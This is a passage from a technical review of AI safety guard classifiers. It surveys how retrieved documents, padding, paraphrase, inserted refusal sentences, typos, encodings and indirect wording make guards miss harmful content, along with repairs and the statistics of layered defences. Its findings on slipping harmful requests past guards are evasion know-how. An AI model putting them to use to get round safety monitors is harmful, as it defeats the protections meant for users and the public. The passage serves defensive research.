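The passages' relevance explains little of this. Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones in three of the models and more in the other two. A second search tool, which chose passages by meaning instead of shared words, led to fewer changes, but still many.

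The team also tested 1,569 harmless queries, chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Labels changed for about 14% of them, but here two thirds of the changes were corrections. The passages made the guards more likely to answer "safe" whether or not the query was harmful, which reduced false positives and increased misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a query would have a similar effect, except that the shift would not depend on whether a search added documents.

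As output guards, the same five models changed their labels in 5% to 15% of cases, and they ranked differently. The second most stable input guard, gpt-oss-20B, was the least stable output guard, while Llama Guard 4 went from the least stable of the three Llama Guards to the most stable. Stability also varied with the model that wrote the response. A developer therefore can't choose an output guard based on its results as an input guard.

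Simple remedies didn't solve the problem. More reasoning before the verdict reduced gpt-oss-120B's label changes by only about 0.5 points when it was used as an input guard and 1.5 points when it was used as an output guard. Telling the five input guards to ignore the documents reduced changes in three of them, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes. A developer can avoid the problem by showing the input guard only the user's words, but then the guard can't check the documents for hidden instructions.

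In another test, added text had much less effect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, padded harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. They tested five large general-purpose models prompted as guards, and JEV, a commercial guard from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for questions the developer has written. Padding let through at most 5% of the requests that each system had previously flagged. This fits the finding that the gpt-oss models were steadier input guards than the Llama Guards. However, Li and colleagues had tried to include requests close to JEV's threshold, where padding should matter most, but later found that their selection had failed.

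They also sent each system identical input more than once, a check that other tests often omit. The general-purpose models gave a different decision in 4.0% to 8.6% of repeated cases, compared with 1% or less for JEV. If 5% of a general-purpose model's labels change after a prompt is altered, the alteration may therefore not have caused any of those changes.

### Biology tasks

In August 2026, the company LatchBio tested six open guards on its own biosecurity benchmark. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* used 33 tasks with a biological threat, often concealed, and 40 routine research tasks. The company put the data files, including long genetic sequences, directly into each guard's input. It did not compare altered and unaltered versions of the same task, so the results show how the guards handle specialised material but can't isolate the effect of disguise.

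Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but it also blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Overall it was right about 58% of the time, compared with 55% for a guard that passed everything, since 40 of the 73 tasks were routine. Nvidia's Nemotron guard caught 9% of the threats and passed 88% of the routine tasks. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 52%, but LatchBio gives it as roughly 28%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

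Each guard classified every task three times, and the reasons they gave suggest that they were reacting to surface features. Llama Guard 4 cited its weapons category 34 times on routine tasks but only three times on real threats, which it tended to flag as misuse of computer code. The most frequently blocked routine tasks named a well-known disease or hazard. For example, five of the six guards blocked a project on controlling malaria by altering mosquito genes.

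LatchBio started the test a few days after Mistral released Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard that, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, outperforms models up to seven times its size. Shieldstral gave the threats a lower average danger score than the routine tasks, 0.005 against 0.072. In random pairs of one threat and one routine task, it scored the threat higher only 41% of the time. LatchBio calls this ordering backwards, but with so few tasks, a guard scoring at random could also produce 41%. Either way, changing the threshold cannot make Shieldstral useful for these tasks. Four of the six guards also had no biosecurity policy beyond their general categories, though Shieldstral had one and still performed poorly.

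### Guards released in late 2026

Shieldstral does better on general safety material. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compare their company's new guard with 14 others on Russian requests, both unaltered and altered in eight ways, mostly in spelling and layout. The team wrote the requests itself, and the company had trained its guard on five of the eight alterations.

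| Guard | Parameters | Missed, unaltered → altered | False positives, unaltered → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 8% → 15% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 14% → 21% | 7% → 12% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 10% → 16% | 9% → 11% |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | 3 billion | 13% → 24% | 4% → 8% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% → 13% | 2% → 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 43% → 38% | 2% → 8% |
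| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 38% → 16% | 7% → 24% |

The changes in error rates are approximate because the unaltered and altered sets contain different mixes of requests. Miss rates rose by 6 to 19 points in 11 of the 14 guards compared with HiveTraceGuard-Pro. In the other three, all Llama Guards, miss rates fell while false positive rates rose, much as would happen if those guards flagged odd spelling as a sign of harm. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on altered text, but its miss rate still rose by 8 points and its false positive rate by about 11. One kind of alteration caused it to block 26% of harmless requests.

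Shieldstral came fourth of the 15 guards across all the benchmarks that Oblakov and colleagues ran. It finished ahead of a guard five times its size but behind guards with 2 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Mistral AI's claim is therefore plausible for general safety tests, but it is no guarantee of performance in a specialised field such as biology.

Li and colleagues tested JEV in October 2026 and found it hard to fool on harmful requests, but it blocked 27% of harmless ones, compared with 9% to 17% for the general-purpose models. When requests were translated into Chinese, each of the six systems missed 8% to 14% of those it had previously flagged, and none was clearly best. The systems ranked differently on phishing emails. JEV caught only 62% of the unaltered emails, and several kinds of false context made it miss 19% to 29% of those. One added sentence of false context had no effect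 on JEV but made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before.

### Rankings, size and age

Llama Guard 3 8B shows how much a ranking depends on the test. It missed 1% of Bassani and Sanchez's unaltered prompts and about 78% of the harmful prompts in Young's collection. Bassani and Sanchez's prompts are short, blunt requests, while most of Young's are long jailbreak texts. In She and colleagues' test, it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on user queries and the least steady on responses.

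The Granite family is more consistent. Some of its members miss fewer altered or unfamiliar prompts than most other guard models, but they tend to produce more false positives. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall in Young's test and blocked 25.7% of the harmless prompts.

Young concludes that smaller guards may generalise better, because the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% overall and the eight-billion version scored 48.4%. But the smaller version also blocked far more harmless prompts, which lowers overall accuracy only slightly because two thirds of the test prompts are harmful. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, the two versions score about 61% and 60%. The smaller ShieldGemma still outscores the larger one on that measure, at about 70% to 64%.

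In other tests, larger guards did modestly better. In the Joint Research Centre study, the worst typing error got 44% of harmful prompts past the small Llama Guard 3 and 20% past the large one. On altered Russian requests, the three sizes of Qwen3Guard missed 21%, 18% and 15%, from smallest to largest. The gain is smaller on unaltered text. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the same three sizes scored 79.2, 81.1 and 81.3 for detecting harmful responses, on a scale that combines misses and false positives.

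Newer guards are not reliably better either. Llama Guard 4 is newer and 50% larger than Llama Guard 3 8B, but *RealGuard* gives it slightly lower scores on both requests (65.5 against 68.8) and responses (64.4 against 65.1). It was also far less stable when She et al. added documents to user queries. On the altered Russian requests, it missed fewer than half as many harmful requests as its predecessor but blocked three times as many harmless ones.

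## Why small changes fool guards, and what training can repair

A guard learns to recognise harm from labelled examples. Any feature that separates the two labels in those examples can influence its verdicts, even if the feature has nothing to do with harm. Machine-learning researchers call this a learned shortcut. Adding or removing the feature can flip the verdict while the harmful content stays the same.

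### Refusal phrases as a shortcut

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found such a shortcut in output guards, which is to treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety. They first audited the responses to harmful prompts in two public training sets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". The imbalance probably arises because developers often get safe responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training. The resulting data contain very few responses that include a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway, so a guard can do well in training by relying on the shortcut.

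To test this, the team inserted a short refusal sentence into harmful responses and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used three such sentences and measured the "detection failure rate", or DFR@3:

DFR@3 = (number of harmful responses that the guard flagged at first but passed after at least one of the three insertions) / (number of harmful responses)

Responses that the guard had already missed stay in the denominator, so DFR@3 can't exceed the guard's original recall. As a control, the team did the same with three neutral sentences, such as a fact about a capital city. The table gives results for nine guards from six families, with the sentence added to the start of each of 282 harmful responses from the WildGuardTest collection. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

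| Guard | Refusals in its training data | Refusal sentence (DFR@3) | Neutral sentence | Refusal sentence, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | All labelled unharmful | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Nearly all labelled unharmful | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Nearly all labelled unharmful | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
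| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Wider range of safe responses | 5.6% | 5.3% | Not tried |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Wider range of safe responses | 4.9% | 3.6% | Not tried |

WildGuard had caught 67% of the unaltered responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. It did even worse on a second collection, Aegis2 Test, where adding a refusal sentence to the end of the response flipped its verdict on 59% of all harmful responses.

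The ranking fits the training-data explanation. The two Nemotron guards learned from data that included 5,200 extra safe responses, many of which explained the danger or offered other help. Refusal sentences affected these guards little more than neutral ones. But the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not run the more direct test of retraining one guard on balanced data. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusal sentences were only about two points worse than neutral ones, so most of their flips in this test may reflect general instability.

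The guards seem to react to the meaning of a refusal more than to single words. For one refusal sentence, a fragment that expressed no refusal flipped none of WildGuard's verdicts, fragments that expressed a partial refusal flipped 5% to 10%, and the full sentence flipped 21%. Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. When a sentence flipped their harm verdict, the refusal label changed only 19% to 66% of the time, so they often labeled a response harmless without labeling it a refusal.

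The proposed repair switches off parts of the guard instead of retraining it. A search divides the guard's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and neurons into two groups. The first group has to reproduce the guard's correct verdicts when it runs alone, and the second has to reproduce the mistaken ones. A penalty keeps the second group small. The developer then sets the second group's weights to zero. This removed 8.6% of the heads and neurons in WildGuard and 0.7% to 4.3% in the other guards.

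The average DFR@3 across seven guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The search used only sentences at the start of a response, but the average also fell for sentences at the end, from 12.2% to 2.8%. On a collection that the search had not used, it fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The search takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and the repaired guard needs no more computation to run than the original.

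The repaired guards caught more of the unaltered harmful responses (77%, up from 72%), but their F1, a score that combines misses and false positives, barely changed, which implies that false positives rose too. Feng and colleagues describe ordinary performance as broadly preserved because F1 was nearly flat. The published scores imply that the average false positive rate rose from about 3.7% to 5.7%, and that it roughly doubled to 12% for the small Llama Guard 3. Part of the gain may therefore come from the guards being stricter.

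### Sensitivity to wording

Pinneri and Louizos studied a more general weakness by testing guards on paraphrased chatbot responses. Qwen 1.5, the small model that filtered the paraphrases, was less reliable than its headline precision suggests. When it judged two sentences equivalent, human raters agreed only 64% of the time. Its precision passed 90% only when the developers required at least 98% confidence, and it then found just 7% of the true paraphrases. Some of the flips measured in the guards' verdicts may therefore reflect real changes in meaning.

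Two hand-written sets avoid this problem. Each contains 15 to 18 ways of declining to answer or of agreeing with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every way of declining an average safety score above 0.95. Rewording usually makes little difference to this guard, but after certain user prompts it moved the score by as much as 0.99, almost the whole scale, which reversed the verdict.

Among responses that a guard had confidently labelled safe, at most 0.8% had an automatic paraphrase with the opposite label. Among those confidently labelled unsafe, 36% to 75% did, although these rates may be based on very few responses.

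The repair trains the guard to give all the paraphrases of a response one shared score. If the *n* paraphrases have safety scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the shared target is *p̂*, training minimises the average distance from the target:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ⱼ − *p̂*|

Training doesn't require labelled responses, so the choice of target matters a great deal. Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. The two high scores pull the mean up to 0.49. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target by converting the scores to log-odds and checking which way they are skewed. If a few scores are unusually high, as here, they use the 25th percentile, which is 0.25. If a few are unusually low, they use the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, they use the 40th.

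Training lowered the average flip rates of six guards from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled responses rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five guards and fell by 0.1 points in the sixth. The method adjusts a small number of weights, runs on one graphics processor and adds no computation when the guard is in use. Pinneri and Louizos don't report false positive rates. Training made the Granite guards' scores less reliable as probabilities, so an operator would have to choose new thresholds for those guards.

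A guard can be consistent and still be wrong. If it wrongly rates most wordings of a harmful response as safe, this training pushes it towards rating the remaining wordings as safe too. The small ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate after training, 7%, but its accuracy was only 49%.

The gain only partly carried over to four unfamiliar styles, including legal language and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell in all six guards, but flips among confidently safe responses rose in three, including the larger Granite guard, where they went from 19% to 27%.

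Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varied only how openly a request states its aim. The experiment used indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, and AI judges and two people checked that the intent had stayed the same. With thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot messages, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. The rate rose from 40% to 99% for Qwen3Guard, from 54% to 99% for WildGuard, and from 59% to 76% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

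Karne then altered Qwen3Guard's activations instead of the text. Adding the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of a request raised the share of indirect requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random alteration of the same size had almost no effect, but one calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm, though Karne tried the intervention on only one guard.

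### The gap in ability

Guards are often much smaller than the base models they protect, so a base model may be able to interpret text that its guard cannot. Training the guard on more examples of harmful content would not fix this, because the guard would still be unable to extract the meaning it is supposed to classify.

Small changes may fool guards partly because of how language models split text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelling can break it into several rare fragments, and the model then has to reconstruct the word. Larger models have usually had more training in doing this. But David and colleagues found that a typo can disturb a model's activations even when the number of tokens stays the same. In three models, one wrong letter rotated the activations at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while the activations at the end of two different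 prompts differed by about 35 degrees in one of the models. Most of the disturbance disappeared within ten tokens, and the model usually still understood the request. A probe that reads the disturbed token can therefore miss a malicious message that the model understands. A difference in ability between the guard and the model can't explain that miss, because the probe reads the model's own activations.

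Some evidence does support the ability explanation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards of five sizes on the same data. The larger guards caught more attacks and, when used as input guards, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models lose less of their ability when working with complex encodings. A developer who upgrades the base model but keeps the old guard may therefore widen the gap in ability between the two.

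In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. For each guard, they trained a probe to recognise harmful content from the guard's activations on ordinary text, then applied it unchanged to 19 encoded versions of the same prompts. If the probe finds harmful content but the guard returns "safe", the guard's activations represented that content, so the miss is unlikely to come from an inability to read the encoded text.

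After corrections, the probe worked on only three encodings in one guard and four in the other. A standard significance test had initially given 17 and 12, because the probe was partly detecting the length of a prompt or recognising particular prompts from its training. For one disguise that altered the characters without replacing the words, both guards let through 7 or 8 of every 100 harmful prompts, even though the probe could detect their content.

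Neither guard blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts in any true cipher. The probe could not show whether the guards had understood these prompts, so Zhang and colleagues classify them as unmeasured. The language models underlying the two guards couldn't decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings at all, so inability to decode probably explains the failures on many of them. The experiment did not test whether the base models behind such guards could decode the text.

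The ability gap is therefore a plausible reason why guards miss heavily encoded text, although the evidence is mostly indirect. It is a poor explanation for Karne's results, because the indirect requests were in ordinary English and the same guard caught far more of them after training.

### Cleaning up the text first

Developers can convert text that a guard can't read into a readable form before classification, a step known as normalisation. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a layer that detects encoded prompts and decodes them before Llama Guard classifies them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system recovers much of the performance lost to encoding. It also fine-tunes Llama Guard on jailbreak prompts, so its overall results reflect both decoding and fine-tuning.

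Recovering the text can cause many false positives. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested four text-only guards on harmful requests hidden in images, which such guards cannot see. Giving them the recovered text raised the share of harmful requests they blocked by 69 to 84 points. It also raised the share of harmless items they blocked, by only 9 points for Llama Guard 3 but by about 70 for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. The last two would then catch most hidden requests but also block most harmless images that contain text. The guards caught the most harmful requests when they received the raw transcript, and missed more when it was rewritten first.

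Normalising text with a fixed rule that replaces unusual characters takes very little compute, while transcribing an image may require another large model. Normalisation also works only on changes that its rules or decoder can handle.

### Training on altered examples

A developer can also add altered texts to the training data. Typing errors had lowered the detection rate of David and colleagues' probe by 12 points, and training it on messages with such errors reduced the drop to 3.7 points. A different method reduced the drop to 0.6 points. They added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations there, where most of the disturbance had faded. This happens in a side copy of the computation, so it doesn't affect the answer, and it requires processing only a few more tokens.

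Karne's experiments with Qwen3Guard show how the choice of training examples can create new shortcuts. The second column covers harmful requests that the guard had not trained on and that a base model answered. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary messages.

| Training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests with an alarming word blocked | Harmful requests caught on 24 unseen benchmarks |
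|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

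When only the harmful training requests came in three wordings, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a warning sign and flagged harmless indirect requests. Adding indirect harmless requests largely removed these false positives. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which developers often do to reduce false positives, erased the whole gain on unseen benchmarks. Those requests were mostly indirect and all labeled "safe", so the guard learned to discount indirect wording. WildGuardMix has the same problem, because its refusals appear only under the harmless label.

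The best mixtures improved results on unseen tests without making the guard larger or slower. But compared with the original guard, all the resulting guards blocked many more harmless requests containing an alarming word, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process.

### Training data from written rules

Sharma and colleagues generate such variety on a large scale for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They start from a list of written rules, which they call a constitution. It names forbidden kinds of content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and similar but permitted kinds, such as school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes requests for all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.

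The developers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and placing them in known jailbreak formats, often combining these methods. They use another model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also add ordinary harmless text to the training set to limit false positives.

This first generation has separate input and output guards, both fine-tuned from language models. After every token, the output guard predicts whether the complete response will be harmful, and it stops the response if the score passes a threshold. Training adds up the prediction errors at every token, so the guard learns to decide early. Later in training, the score used at each token gradually shifts toward the highest score so far. This matches real use, where the system can't take back a decision to stop.

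Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 5,681 attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. These attempts used types of alteration that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to below 5% with the guards. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and running costs rose by 23.7%. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic. To lower that rate, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of alteration.

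The gain therefore held on unfamiliar alterations, at least in a static test on one subject. The result may be slightly inflated, because the team picked the thresholds that caught the most attempts in its own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. More training data and more kinds of alteration both generally improved detection, which suggests that varied examples contribute to the gain.

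### Judging whole exchanges and reading activations

Constitutional Classifiers++, the second generation, uses an exchange classifier that judges the request and the response so far together. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training method for it, because a guard trained to judge requests also worked on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the pair of guards it replaced, but it blocked 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the pair. Paid testers also found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt.

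Cunningham and colleagues then reduced computation by adding an activation probe as a first check. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the original pair, but it blocks slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier alone.

Training a probe is difficult here because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. If the same innocent sentence opens harmful and harmless answers equally often, ordinary training would push its score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes. They also weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the averaged score. Tokens with low scores then have little effect on training, while confident false alarms have a large effect.

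The team tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. Using activations from every layer of the base model, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a separate guard model, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The final system combines the two scores when the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard model.

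The experiment tested the probe with new testers but on a familiar subject, and it did not vary typing errors or directness separately. Probes that read activations can still be sensitive to wording. The two probes that Karne trained on another base model flagged 43% and 45% of indirect harmful requests, compared with 94% and 99% of blunt ones. Averaging over tokens should help more with typing errors than with indirect wording. In tests by David and colleagues, a few errors near the end of a message cost a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens 0.9 points, compared with 12.0 points for a probe that read a single token. The averaging probe still lost 4.5 points when every second word contained an error.

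## The arithmetic of combining a guard with a refusing model

Even a weak guard can be worth having, because a request it misses does harm only if the base model also complies. Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The usual argument for it is that failure rates multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this rule for any number of layers and notes that it needs correcting where the layers don't fail independently.

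How often safeguards all fail together can depend heavily on whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

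### The chance that both layers fail

Suppose a guard misses 40% of a set of perturbed harmful requests, and the base model, tested on the same set without the guard, complies with 10%. For each request, let *A* be 1 if the guard misses it and 0 otherwise, and let *B* be 1 if the model complies and 0 otherwise. The averages of *A* and *B* are the two failure rates, *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.1.

The product *AB* is 1 only when both layers fail, so its average is the chance of a co-failure. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from that average gives the covariance of *A* and *B*. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to safeguards around a language model:

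P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here the first term is 0.04 and the square root is about 0.147. Any request that gets past both layers must get past each one, so the result can't exceed the smaller failure rate, 10%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 requests, 100 of which the model alone would answer.

| Overlap between failures | *ρ* | Harmful answers with the guard | Harmful answers prevented by the guard |
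|---|---|---|---|
| Guard catches everything the model would answer | −0.27 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent failures | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Heavy overlap | 0.34 | 90 | 10 |
| Guard misses everything the model would answer | 0.41 | 100 | 0 |

If failures are independent, a guard that misses 40% of requests still cuts the share that succeed from 10% to 4%. At a correlation of about 0.34, it cuts the share only to 9%. The guard's overall miss rate is 40% in every row, but its miss rate on the 100 requests that the model would answer changes. Only that rate determines how much security the guard adds, because the model refuses the other 900 anyway.

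The highest possible correlation here is 0.41, so 0.34 is stronger than it may sound. Two yes-or-no outcomes can have a correlation of 1 only if they are equally common. When *p*₂ is the smaller rate, the maximum is √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₂))). Correlations from different pairs of layers are therefore hard to compare unless the tester also reports the failure rates.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) proposes a more readable scale, the number of independent layers that would give the same co-failure rate. This number is the logarithm of the co-failure rate divided by the logarithm of √(*p*₁*p*₂). In the example, independent failures give exactly 2, and a co-failure rate of 9% gives 1.50. Complete overlap gives 1.43 rather than 1 because the layers have unequal failure rates, so Yang reports this minimum next to each result.

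Yang tested the multiplication rule on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. The rule predicts that both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. Those rules and one of the same judges both missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the text-matching rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

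These layers check an agent's actions, so the figures don't transfer directly to a guard and a refusing model. Yang also doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent. With only 7 to 14 co-failures in a sample, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a moderate true correlation in either direction, and a formal test could not rule that out for any of the four pairs.

### When a better guard adds nothing

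A developer can improve a guard without improving the system. Suppose retraining cuts the guard's miss rate from 40% to 30%, but the base model would have refused all the newly caught requests. The attack success rate then stays at 4%. Yang observed this with extra rules for cloud computing, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no action that any group of three judges had missed.

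Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable safeguard is often more useful than a better one if its failures overlap less with those of the other layers. For example, a second guard might miss only 20% of the requests, but its misses might include 90 of the 100 that the model would answer. Tested alone, this guard would miss half as many requests as the original. Combined with the model, it would let 9% of requests succeed, compared with 4% for the original guard if that guard's failures were independent of the model's.

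Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, also argue that the two best intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer network for attacks) are not necessarily the best pair. They recommend "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For a guard, that would mean concentrating its training on requests that the base model answers.

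### What the older research found

Before language models existed, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. The versions would run side by side and vote on the output. Their calculations assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program, and the researchers ran each version on one million random test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently at the same individual rates.

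Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, though they also consider other explanations. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends it.

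Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proved that uneven difficulty across inputs is enough to produce this effect. Let *θ(x)* be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programs come from programmers chosen at random, both fail on *x* with probability *θ(x)*². The average of *θ(x)*² exceeds the square of the average of *θ(x)* by the variance of *θ(x)*. The programs therefore fail independently only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally hard.

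Littlewood and Strigini use a version of this result for two different kinds of detector. If detectors *A* and *B* miss attack *x* with probabilities *θ*_A(*x*) and *θ*_B(*x*), and their average miss rates are *Q*_A and *Q*_B, then:

P(both miss) = *Q*_A*Q*_B + cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. Two detectors with different weaknesses can therefore do better than independence predicts.

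Researchers who study ensembles, groups of classifiers whose outputs a system combines, also hold that combining helps when the members make different mistakes. Measuring those differences is harder. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten statistics for doing so and, after their experiments, doubted that such measures help much in building real ensembles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using different versions of a program brings some gain in reliability, but that the size of the gain depends on how much their failures overlap, which is hard to assess.

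### What raises and lowers the correlation

The covariance formula shows how a guard and a base model can have correlated failures without influencing each other. The table gives two hypothetical mixtures of requests, each split evenly between two types. In both mixtures, the guard misses 40% of requests overall and the base model complies with 10%, and the two layers fail independently within each type.

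| Mixture | Type of request | Guard misses | Model complies | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven difficulty | Hard | 70% | 18% | 12.6% |
| Uneven difficulty | Easy | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Encoding | Encoded | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Encoding | Plain | 10% | 18% | 1.8% |

If the two layers failed independently, 4% of all requests would succeed. The figure rises to 6.4% when the same requests are hard for both layers to stop, and falls to 1.6% when the guard often misses encoded text that the model rarely answers.

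Difficulty seems to be an important cause of correlation in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute most of the correlation in their main experiment to some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses.

Shared training data could have a similar effect, since a guard and a base model that learned from the same collections of harmful prompts may have the same gaps. *CivicShield* (2026) warns that when several layers rely on the meaning of a text, an attack that evades one may evade the others. Choosing layers from different developers may not be enough to prevent this. Yang found no clear advantage in pairing judges from different companies once records confirmed which model had answered.

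A single disguise can also fool both layers, for example when a harmful purpose is worded so mildly that neither the guard nor the model recognises it. Yang tested this with encoded or indirect commands, but disguised actions got past both judges in a pair less often than undisguised ones. That result rests on very few cases, since no pair of judges both missed the same disguised action more than three times, and nobody had optimised the disguises against the judges.

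Heavy encoding that the guard can't decode lowers the correlation between the guard's failures and the base model's if the model decodes the request and refuses, or can't decode it either. It raises the correlation if the model decodes the request and complies.

Measuring both layers separately for each type of request puts an upper limit on how often requests get past both, even when the correlation within each type is unknown. Littlewood and Strigini take the smaller of the two failure rates for each type and average these across types. In the encoding mixture, the smaller rates are 2% and 10%, so at most 6% of requests can succeed. In the difficulty mixture, the limit is still 10%.

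All these averages are based on a fixed mixture of requests, but attackers choose which requests to send. Someone who sends only the hard requests in the table succeeds 12.6% of the time, about twice the average for the mixture. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with redundant software fails here, because ordinary inputs aren't chosen to exploit weaknesses that the layers share.

### Three meanings of "both layers fail"

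The formula requires a test in which both layers receive the same inputs. Attack tests often produce a different kind of result, because the tester searches for new prompts for each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

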